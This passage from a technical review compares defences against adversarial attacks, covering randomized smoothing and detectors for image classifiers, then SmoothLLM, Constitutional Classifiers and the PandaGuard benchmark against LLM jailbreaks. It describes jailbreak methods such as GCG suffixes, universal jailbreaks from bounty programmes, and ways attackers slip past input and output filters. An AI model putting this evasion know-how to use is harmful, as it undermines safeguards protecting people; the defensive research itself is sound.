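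They found the same pattern on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 and 500 votes per image. One defence, BaRT, applied up to six random transformations. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised its accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class were nearly impossible against a model that had not learned to handle heavy noise, but worked much more often after fine-tuning.

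The two groups measured different things and considered attacks of very different sizes, so this result need not contradict the smoothing results, where training on noise was essential. Gao and colleagues left out images that the model already got wrong, whereas certified accuracy counts them as failures. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 12, while the best ImageNet models of Salman and colleagues in 2019 had a certified accuracy of only 17% at a radius of 3.5. Noise training can therefore protect against small changes without stopping much larger ones. Gao and colleagues accept that smoothing remains useful for certification.

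### Whether the randomness itself helps

Voting over noisy copies of an image may work even when the noise is predictable. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made three random defences deterministic by reusing the same noise for every query. For smoothing on CIFAR-10, the random and fixed versions had almost the same accuracy under PGD with about five or more copies. The protection therefore came from combining answers at several points around the image. A defence based on an energy model, which shifts noisy images towards more typical ones, also performed about equally well in both versions.

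DiffPure was a partial exception. It scored 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when alternating between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating among three patterns matched the score with fresh noise. As in Nie and colleagues' own tests, the fresh noise may mostly have weakened the attack.

Drawing fresh noise for each query also gives an attacker more chances. If an attacked image fools a random defence 1% of the time, an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, whereas a deterministic defence would give the same answer every time. A base model that handles noise well reduces this problem because its votes tend to be nearly unanimous, so the result rarely changes between queries.

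The number of noise draws also affects how testers should score an attack. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that they should judge it against the average prediction over enough draws, because an attack can otherwise appear to succeed through one unlucky draw. Evaluations typically used only 10 to 30 draws. Averaging is a fair way to measure the averaged classifier, but if a deployed system draws fresh noise and the attacker needs only one success, a single unlucky draw should count as a successful attack.

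Fixing the noise also has a drawback, because the smoothing certificate applies to the most likely answer over all possible noise. It does not cover an attacker who knows the fixed patterns and tailors an image to them. Lucas and colleagues' PGD tests suggest that this mattered little with five or more copies, but they do not guarantee it.

Many random defences have too little randomness to hinder even an ordinary attack. Gao and colleagues attacked five published ones using PGD without averaging over random draws, and succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. PGD's many small steps had the same effect as averaging. Heavier noise does require averaging. In Salman and colleagues' tests on smoothed classifiers, an attack that used one draw per step was weaker than PGD on the model without noise, and more draws strengthened it, up to about 128.

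*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) found that three random pre-processing defences helped against attackers who did not know about them. Fully informed attackers defeated all three, though they needed more steps or larger changes when there was more randomness. Tramèr and colleagues likewise conclude that adding randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for it.

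### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses voting to defend language models against jailbreaks. It copies the prompt several times and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each copy. It then checks which of the model's replies are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority.

The defence relies on the fragility of some attacks. GCG, for example, uses gradients to find a nonsensical suffix that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Robey and colleagues tested these suffixes on the language models Vicuna and Llama 2. With some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

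They formalise this by calling a suffix *$k$-unstable* if the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change, and works otherwise. Consider a 200-character prompt in which the suffix takes up half. If SmoothLLM changes 20 characters at random, about 10 of them will fall in the suffix. The chance of a safe reply then depends heavily on $k$:

| $k$ | One copy safe | Majority of 11 safe |
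|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 59% | 74% |
| 12 | 24% | 3% |

The value of $k$ depends on the model as well as the suffix. If an attack only just works on a robust model, changing a few characters may be enough to make it fail, and SmoothLLM would then help that model more. But a robust model might also force the attacker to find a suffix that survives more character changes.

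There is a second reason to expect compounding. The assumption that the attack fails once the suffix is broken holds only if the model refuses the harmful request that remains, which now has some spelling mistakes. Suppose the random changes break the suffix in 90% of copies. If the model refuses the plain request 95% of the time, about 86% of copies are safe, and a majority vote over 11 copies is safe 99.8% of the time. If it refuses only half of the time, 45% of copies are safe and the vote is safe just 37% of the time. If it never refuses, the defence does not help. SmoothLLM's benefit should therefore compound with how often a model refuses plain requests, even if the suffix attack succeeds against every undefended model.

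The published results cannot confirm that a robust model benefits more from random noise and majority voting. Robey and colleagues report lower success rates for four attacks on several language models. The rates for two of the attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, fall to almost zero, which makes it hard to see any difference between models.

Robey and colleagues also report that SmoothLLM withstands adaptive versions of GCG. A harder test would use persuasive requests in ordinary language, which keep their meaning when a few characters change. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a defence that instead votes over rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than earlier defences on three language models. An attacker could still search for a request that works in most rewrites,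 just as an attacker on images can look for a change that works under most noise. Independent researchers do not appear to have run such a search against either defence on models that differ in base robustness.

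## Detecting and rejecting attacked images

A detector protects a classifier by withholding the classifier's answer when an image looks suspicious. This doesn't require a robust base model. In one careful experiment, rejection helped most with a classifier that was almost always wrong under attack but often gave its wrong answers with low confidence. Making a classifier more robust can still make some detectors more useful, mainly because they then reject fewer ordinary images. There is little evidence that it makes attacks easier to spot.

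### When an attack succeeds

Once a classifier has a detector, the attacker needs a single image that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong. If $x$ is the original image and $y$ its correct label, the attacked image $x'$ must satisfy

$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad D(x')=\text{accept},\qquad f(x')\ne y,$$

where $D$ is the detector and $f$ the classifier.

A detector could defeat every attack by rejecting every image. To keep such a detector from scoring well, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives credit for an image only if the system accepts and correctly labels the unaltered version, and the attacker finds no altered version that the system accepts but mislabels. Suppose a detector rejects 5 of 100 clean images and the classifier mislabels 10 of the other 95. If the attacker finds such a version for 25 of the remaining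 85, the system scores 60%.

Under this rule, a detector placed in front of a perfectly robust classifier could only do harm, by rejecting clean images. Robustness at that level therefore inevitably substitutes for detection.

The rule also treats rejecting an attacked image as equal to classifying it correctly. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this lets a system reject slightly altered images that it could have labelled correctly. They penalise a rejection more when the image has changed less. This penalty matters more with a hardened classifier, which can label more of the attacked images correctly. Their method combines adversarial training with a rejection rule based on how consistent the predictions are. On CIFAR-10, it lowers the total loss by at least 7.3% under adaptive attacks.

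### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proves that anyone with a robust detector can build a robust classifier from it, though a very slow one. Suppose the system earns credit for an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the image, return its label.
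2. If it rejects the image, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image that it accepts.
3. Return the label of that image.

The search always has something to find, because the clean image $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image $x'$, but that image cannot be far from $x$:

$$\|x'-x\|\le\|x'-\hat{x}\|+\|\hat{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon.$$

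The system accepts no misclassified inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ must be right. The new classifier therefore withstands changes of $\varepsilon/2$ wherever the detector withstands changes of $\varepsilon$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search makes this classifier impractical because, for a neural network, it is a non-convex optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve reliably. But the search happens after training and needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation, so a detector that implies a classifier more robust than any yet built deserves suspicion, even if that classifier would be too slow to use. He acknowledges that nobody has shown that extra computation cannot help.

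The proof also works in reverse. A developer can turn a classifier into a detector by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$. The score of this system at $\varepsilon$ is the classifier's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$, so its gain over the classifier alone is

$$\text{accuracy at }\varepsilon/2-\text{accuracy at }\varepsilon.$$

This gives a theoretical reason to expect a more robust classifier to gain more from the defence, up to a point. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has almost no accuracy at either 4/255 or 8/255, so it would gain nothing. The best hardened classifier in Tramèr's comparison scored 79% at 4/255. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that even the best classifiers hardly exceeded 67% at 8/255. A perfect search would therefore add about 12 points or more.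 The gain would shrink again for a classifier that was nearly as accurate at 8/255 as at 4/255.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match this factor of two. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 and a separately developed detector with 37% at 8/255.

### An audit of published detectors

Tramèr used his proof to check 14 published detectors. He estimated the score that each paper's results implied, then compared it with the accuracy of the best known classifier at half the budget. Twelve detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known, usually by a wide margin. For example, Miller and colleagues' results implied a score of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9, but the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Most of the designers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks.

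A detector can pass this check and still fail under attack. Roth and colleagues' detector passed, with an implied 66% at 8/255 against 79% for the best classifier at 4/255, but Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it along with twelve other defences. They found that an effective way to beat many detectors is to choose an ordinary image from another class and alter the attacked image until the network's internal features for the two match, which leaves little evidence of the attack in the features those detectors rely on.

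The proof shows that a strong detector implies the existence of a robust classifier, but that classifier is the whole system plus a search. The deployed base model can be fragile on its own, as long as it correctly classifies the images that the detector accepts.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (2023) points out that the proof covers systems that use rejection alone. For some problems, combining rejection with transduction (adapting the model to the unlabelled test images) can give guarantees that neither method gives alone.

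### Rejecting low-confidence answers

The simplest detector rejects an image when the classifier's confidence in its answer falls below a threshold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained a classifier to suit this rule. Standard adversarial training teaches the model to give the correct label confidently on attacked images. Their method teaches it to become less certain as the image changes. For a change $\delta$ within the budget and $K$ classes, the training target is

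$$\lambda\,(\text{correct label})+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}.$$

At half the budget, $\lambda$ is already about 0.001, so the target gives each of ten classes a probability of almost exactly 10%.

Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Their main attack maximised the model's confidence in a wrong class, which targets the classifier and the rejection rule together. The table gives error rates in per cent under this attack, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). With rejection, only misclassified images that the model accepts count as errors.

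| Training | CIFAR-10, no rejection | CIFAR-10, rejection | SVHN, no rejection | SVHN, rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Adversarial | 61.3 | 60.9 | 56.9 | 54.9 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 95.0 | 63.0 | 91.0 | 38.5 |

The benefit of rejection depended much more on what the model had learned to do under attack than on its base robustness. Rejection didn't help the ordinary classifier, because the attacker could make it confidently wrong. The adversarially trained classifier gained only 0.4 points, or about four of the 1,000 test images, which is little evidence that robustness and rejection compound. The calibrated classifier gained 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 52.5 on SVHN, even though without rejection it was nearly as fragile as the ordinary one.

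On CIFAR-10, the calibrated system did worse than adversarial training with rejection when Stutz and colleagues took the worst result from seven kinds of attack. Its error rate was 68.4%, compared with 62.7%. On SVHN it kept its lead, with 39.1% against 56.0%. It also did much better under $\ell_2$ attacks, which neither model had seen in training, with an error rate of 52.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.4%.

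A weak attack would have exaggerated these gains. On SVHN, increasing the attack from 200 to 1,000 steps raised the calibrated system's error rate from 5.0% to 22.8%, while the adversarially trained system's rose from 46.2% to 49.9%. The final CIFAR-10 result passes Tramèr's check comfortably, since it implies a classifier with only about 32% accuracy at half the budget.

Pang and colleagues also tried confidence thresholds on ordinary and hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers, this time allowing the rule to reject up to 5% of correctly classified images. With rejection, accuracy among the accepted images under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 0.22% to 0.18% for the ordinary classifier and rose from 53.58% to 57.23% for the hardened one.

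This apparent compounding may not be real, because the attack ignored the rejection rule and the score leaves out most of any benefit to the ordinary classifier. If the rule had rejected half of that classifier's wrong answers and none of its right ones, accuracy would have risen only to about 0.44%. Tramèr's scoring would count all those rejections as successful defences.

Pang and colleagues' method trains a second output to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. When the classifier's confidence is above one half, this probability is above one half if the answer is right and below it if the answer is wrong, so an accurate estimate would separate right answers from wrong ones. In practice, the method raised accuracy among accepted images on a hardened classifier from 57.30% to 58.21% under a 100-step PGD attack that targeted only the classifier. It also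 beat simpler rejection rules under attacks on both the classifier and the second output, but those tests included no ordinary classifier, so they don't show how the benefit depends on base robustness.

The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of rejection rule. Under AutoAttack, rejection appeared to raise a hardened classifier's accuracy from 48.62% to 84.32%. AutoAttack is designed only to fool the classifier, so the classifier probably assigns low confidence to many of the images that fool it, which makes them easy to reject.

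### Wider margins and fewer false alarms

There is better evidence that adversarial training helps detectors that use the classifier's *margin*, the difference between its two highest class scores. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a small attack cannot move an image far past the boundary between two classes.

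Suppose the difference between any two class scores can change by at most $M$ for each unit of $\ell_2$ distance. If the model classifies the clean image correctly, a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ can put a wrong class ahead of the right one by at most $M\varepsilon$. A detector that rejects every image whose top score leads the second-highest by $M\varepsilon$ or less will therefore catch every successful attack of that size. If $M$ is 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the detector has to reject every image with a lead of 2 or less.

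A detector that rejects images whose margins fall below a threshold also rejects clean images with small margins. Adversarial training widens the margins on clean images, so the detector rejects fewer of them. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, adversarial training cut the false alarm rate of one of Zhang and colleagues' detectors from 93.6% to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

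The detector is useless with the ordinary classifier but might be usable with the hardened one, so the two defences compound in a practical sense. But a system that rejects 32.2% of clean images cannot score above 67.8% under Tramèr's rule. If the hardened classifier alone has robust accuracy above 67.8% at this budget, adding the detector lowers the score.

The guarantee is also weaker on standard networks, where a useful value of $M$ is too hard to compute, so Zhang and colleagues use a local estimate instead. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected all the attacks tested, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them.

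Detectors without guarantees need strong adaptive tests. *Learning to Verify* (2026) adds a separate verifier to a fixed classifier and attacks both together. It also refines images produced by AutoAttack to evade the verifier, which addresses the weakness in AutoAttack described above. Repeating these attacks on an ordinary and a hardened version of the same classifier would show how the classifier's robustness affects the defence.

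### Whether robust models make attacks easier to spot

The attack had to make a ball look like a cube to fool McDonald and colleagues' most robust model, while noise was enough to fool a weaker one. A detector might catch the change in shape more easily than the noise. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of visibility when comparing detectors on ordinary and robust classifiers.

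Pang and colleagues come closest to testing whether a robust classifier makes attacked images easier to detect, but their experiment shows only that a rejection rule can force larger changes. They searched for the smallest change that would beat a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, with and without their rejection rule. Beating both took a change 2.6 times as large per pixel, or 3.8 times as large in the $\ell_2$ norm, as beating the classifier alone. The rule accepted an attacked image only if it scored higher than half of the training images, and a detector that strict would reject about half of all ordinary images.

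Stutz and colleagues' results count against the idea that more visible changes are easier to detect, at least for confidence thresholds. Doubling the attacker's budget allowed more visible changes, but the error rate of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 system rose from 62.7% to 93.7% with rejection in place. Stutz and colleagues also altered images of pure random noise to raise the classifier's confidence. A person would see at once that these were not photographs, but the threshold still accepted 75.0% of them with the adversarially trained classifier, 83.3% with the ordinary one and none with the calibrated one.

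Hardening may remove the signals that some detectors need. Pang and colleagues fitted several detectors based on feature statistics to hardened classifiers and found them poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two of them scored 0.588 and 0.461 under PGD, compared with 0.768 for plain confidence. They attribute this to the irregular way hardened classifiers arrange their features. A hardened classifier also gets many attacked images right, so detecting an attack is no longer the same as detecting a mistake.

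Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Few Large Shifts* that adding a detector can make a system with an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but their own detector might work less well with such a classifier. It relies on attacks causing unusually large changes between a few of the network's layers, which happened with 88% of attacked images and 4% of harmlessly altered ones. Adversarial training reduces how much small pixel changes affect a network, so it might weaken this signal. They did not measure this effect, which is inferred from how the training works.

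A direct counterargument is that attacks on robust models are harder to detect because they look more like natural images. Tramèr describes an extreme case on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One detector's threat model allowed an $\ell_2$ budget of 8.9, more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often turn a 3 into a genuine 8, and no detector could reject that 8 without also rejecting ordinary ones.

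With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an attack cannot change an image so much that a person no longer recognises the original object. But if the changes that fool a robust classifier look less like noise, a detector trained on attacks against an ordinary classifier might miss them until it is retrained.

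## Input and output filters around language models

Developers also screen a language model's prompts, replies or both, usually with a second model. In Anthropic's tests, such filters stopped far more jailbreaks than the model's own refusals did. But there appears to be no published test in which the same trained filters are used with both a weak and a robust model and attackers can adapt to each combination. In a large benchmark of simpler defences, weaker models gained more in percentage points, but that would happen even if the defences stopped the same share of attacks on every model.

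### Three layers and what robustness means

A prompt first goes to an input classifier, which can block it before the model replies. If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse, because its developers trained it to decline harmful requests. If the model answers, an output classifier checks the reply as it is written and can cut it off. A harmful answer reaches the user only if all three layers fail. If their failures were independent, the probability of this would be the product of their miss rates.

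Base robustness means how reliably the model withholds harmful information under attack when it has no filters. This is harder to define than an image classifier's resistance to pixel changes, where the size of the change is limited and the correct label stays the same. A jailbreaker can rewrite the whole prompt, which may change the question. An attack can fail because the model refused, because it lacked the information, or because the rewritten question no longer called for the harmful details.

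A low attack success rate is not always a sign of strong refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took prompts that people had written to get past Anthropic's filters and tried them on a *helpful-only* model, which developers train to be helpful but not to refuse. Only about 16% worked. Refusals can hardly explain why the other 84% failed, and the researchers suspect that the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to avoid the filters.

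### How Anthropic trained the classifiers

The training starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and forbidden. For chemical weapons, explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A helpful-only model writes prompts and replies of both kinds. The researchers add translations, paraphrases, versions that use known jailbreaks, and new model-generated attacks. They also include a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms, then fine-tune language models to distinguish allowed from forbidden text.

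The output classifier estimates after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If an estimate exceeds a threshold, the reply stops there, and later tokens cannot reverse the decision. The training gradually takes this into account by using

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,q_t+\omega\,\max_{\tau\le t}q_\tau,$$

where $q_t$ is the classifier's estimate at token $t$ and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first, the classifier learns from its estimate at every token, which keeps training stable. By the end, only its highest estimate so far counts, as it does in use.

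### Attack success with and without the classifiers

The first version used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to most questions in a domain. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give. However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed.

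The researchers then replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts on systems with fewer defences. The attack success rate was about 16% on the helpful-only model and 14% on the model with refusal training. Adding the input classifier to the second model lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues do not report how the classifiers perform on the helpful-only model, which is the one result missing for a test of compounding. That result would probably have settled little, because the two base models are so similar on these prompts. If the two classifiers let through the same share of attacks on both models, the success rate with classifiers would be about 0.6% for the helpful-only model, compared with 0.5% for the other.

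The prompts also suited the full system better than the other configurations, because people had written them to get past the classifiers. Someone attacking the model alone would have chosen different ones. Replaying them therefore probably makes the undefended model look too robust, whereas the usual worry about replayed attacks is that they make a defence look too good.

A second test supports this. The researchers fine-tuned cheaper classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, put them around a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tested the system on thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to below 5%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

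The researchers had selected jailbreaks that worked on a helpful-only model, so the tested model's refusals stopped only about 14% of them. In the replayed sample, refusal training reduced the number of successful attacks by about an eighth. Both tests measure how much filters add to a model that resists few of the attacks, and neither includes a model with strong refusals.

### The 2026 classifiers

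In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the reply together with the prompt. This matters when a reply looks harmless on its own but not next to the question. To save computation, they then used a small classifier to check every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

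In the final version, a *linear probe* replaces the small classifier. The probe scores each token with a weighted sum of activations from all layers of the guarded model, which computes them anyway. Training the probe is awkward because each exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, and a harmful exchange may have a harmless opening. The researchers average the scores over 16 tokens and give token $t$ a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t}$ in the loss, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A harmless opening then gets a low score and almost no weight, so the probe doesn't have to treat it as harmful.

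About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Participants in a paid programme attacked each version, this time trying to get it to answer eight questions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. The table gives computation as a percentage of what the older design needed.

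| Filter | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computation | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

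The saving in computation is very large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable per query, a split of 13 to 1 or better would still happen about 15% of the time. The researchers also compare the last system's refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.073% from their own test of the older design is the fairer baseline.

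In this table, the guarded model changes along with the filter, and there are no results without filters. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the change of model matters little, because the 2025 tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That may be right for the models tested then, whose refusals stopped few attacks, but a model with much stronger refusals might contribute more. This study therefore can't show compounding either.

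Determined attackers can still beat layered systems. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, and the research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it broke the safeguards of two out of four leading models for under $300 each.

### The same defences on 49 models

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer to the comparison missing from Anthropic's studies. In *PandaGuard*, they tested 49 language models with 19 kinds of jailbreak and nine defences, using 100 harmful requests. Without a defence, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 but more than 20% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Newer models were not consistently more robust. Qwen3 models, for example, could be less robust than the older Qwen2.5.

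The defences generally cut attack success by a third to a half, with larger gains on the more vulnerable models. The paper shows results for individual models only in charts, so the last two rows of this table apply that range to models with attack success rates of 20% and 3% before any defence is added.

| Test | No added defence | With defence | Fall in points | Success divided by | Were the attacks adaptive? |
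|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, input classifier | 14% | 2% | 12 | 7 | Written against the full system, then replayed |
| Sharma and colleagues, both classifiers | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 | 28 | Written against the full system, then replayed |
| Sharma and colleagues, automated test | 86% | Under 5% | Over 81 | Over 17 | Fixed set, partly designed to beat classifiers |
| Shen and colleagues, vulnerable model | 20% | 10% to 13% | 7 to 10 | 1.5 to 2 | Apparently not |
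| Shen and colleagues, robust model | 3% | 1.5% to 2% | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | Apparently not |

The defences seem to substitute for strong refusals when their effect is measured in percentage points, partly because a model that starts with a 3% attack success rate can improve by at most 3 points. It is harder to tell whether the defences also stopped a larger share of attacks on the weaker models.

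The way Shen and colleagues scored the replies could also distort the ratios. Suppose a defence halves the true success rate of attacks, from 20% to 10% on one model and from 2% to 1% on another, and the judge wrongly counts another 1% of replies as harmful in every test. The measured rates would fall from 21% to 11% on the first model, a factor of 1.9, and from 3% to 2% on the second, a factor of 1.5. The judge's errors alone would make the defence look less effective on the more robust model. This is a concern because judges disagreed a lot in this benchmark. Agreement between a rule that looks for refusal phrases and language-model judges was only 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

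Another weakness is that Shen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to write the adversarial prompts for every attack method that needed a language model. This makes the comparison between models more uniform, but a prompt developed with a small open model may be a poor attack on GPT-4o. If the attacks had adapted to the robust models, those models might have started well above 3%, and the defences might have stopped fewer of the attacks.

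Most of the defences are also quite different from Anthropic's classifiers. They reword the prompt or add safety instructions, and one is SmoothLLM, the voting defence described earlier. The clearest example of a filter blocks prompts to which a language model assigns a very low probability. It hardly affected the quality of ordinary replies, but it protected the model less well than rewording did. Some of the stronger defences lowered the quality of replies by up to 25%, and some used up to five times as many tokens. A developer with a robust model would face much the same loss of quality and extra token use for a gain of a point or so.

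### Repeated attempts

A filter can also seem to work better on a robust model because attackers try more than once. Suppose a filter halves the chance $p$ that a single attempt succeeds, from 20% to 10% on a weak model and from 2% to 1% on a robust one. These are the chances of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$, in per cent:

| Attempts | Weak, no filter | Weak, with filter | Robust, no filter | Robust, with filter |
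|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 89 | 65 | 18 | 10 |
| 20 | 99 | 88 | 33 | 18 |
| 100 | Almost 100 | Almost 100 | 87 | 63 |

The filter stops half of the successful attempts on both models, but over 10 attempts it divides the attacker's chance of success by 1.4 on the weak model and by 1.9 on the robust one. In percentage points, the reduction is still larger on the weak model, at 24 points compared with 9. By 20 attempts, the robust model has the larger reduction in points, and by 100 the filter lowers the chance of success by 23 points on the robust model and makes almost no difference on the weak one. Measured in odds, the reduction is larger on the weak model in every row.

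This happens because a persistent attacker will beat the weak model almost regardless of the filter, not because the filter interacts with the model's refusals. The benefit to a developer is still real. If attackers can retry freely, a filter that only halves their success rate per attempt is of little use until the model itself is fairly robust. A tester who wants to know whether the layers interact should report the success rate per attempt as well as across all attempts.

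The calculation assumes that the filter's chance of blocking each attempt is independent of the others. If the filter always blocked half of all harmful requests and never blocked the other half, however the attacker worded them, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 45% of the time on the weak model and 9% on the robust one. Both figures are half of what they would be without the filter, so the apparent compounding disappears. Real filters probably fall between these two cases. In Anthropic's 2025 programme, more than 30 reports included a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest.

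An attacker who needs many answers is less likely to succeed than one who needs a single answer. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of a technical project in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6%. A filter that halved the chance at each step would cut the overall chance by a factor of 1,024 for any base model. Anthropic's testers were looking for a universal jailbreak because it removes most of this protection, since one technique works for nearly every step.

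Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has proved that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. He suggests that developers try to make finding such prompts take more resources than attackers have. By that standard, the filter in the example helps the robust model more, because it adds an average of 50 attempts to each success, compared with 5 on the weak model.

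### Shared blind spots

Anthropic builds its filters from its own Claude models. A filter and the model it guards may misread the same prompts if they were trained on much of the same data. The filter would then partly duplicate strong refusals by the model, and so add less protection.

Choosing a filter from the same family as the model it guards also has advantages. A filter that understands less than the model may miss harmful content that the model can produce. In the 2025 tests, larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks with the same number of false alarms. The filter also only has to classify text, while the model has to be helpful and decide when to refuse.

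The evidence on shared failures comes from comparing filters with each other, not with the model's refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe was therefore not redundant alongside another filter, even though it used the guarded model's own activations.

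However, the exchanges were a fixed set. If the people who wrote them had been trying to get past separate classifiers, their prompts would exploit the weaknesses of those classifiers more than those of a probe they had never faced. The final system's result of one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries is more reassuring, because people were attacking the probe and the classifier together.

Refusal training could improve a probe's accuracy as well as the model's own refusals. If the training makes a model represent harmful requests more distinctly, a probe will have a clearer signal to detect, even when an attack makes the model answer. But an attack could also succeed by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless, and then the refusals and the probe would fail together. A developer could test this by training one probe on a helpful-only model and another on its refusal-trained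 version, then having attackers try to break both models with and without the probes. Neither of Anthropic's papers reports such a test.

Stronger refusals may make attacks easier to flag, depending on the filter. An attacker facing a robust model might need a longer or stranger prompt, which an input classifier could notice. In the 2025 programme, no successful report used well-known jailbreaks that don't hide the harmful intent, though these work on models without classifiers. But the attacker might instead make the request look more innocent, which makes it harder for both the model and the input classifier to recognise as harmful.

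An output classifier checks the model's answer, so it depends less on how the attacker persuaded the model. In the replayed sample, it stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had beaten both the input classifier and the model's refusals. However, if a robust model gives only vague or partial answers under attack, those may be harder to flag than the full instructions a helpful-only model would write, though they would also be less useful to the attacker.

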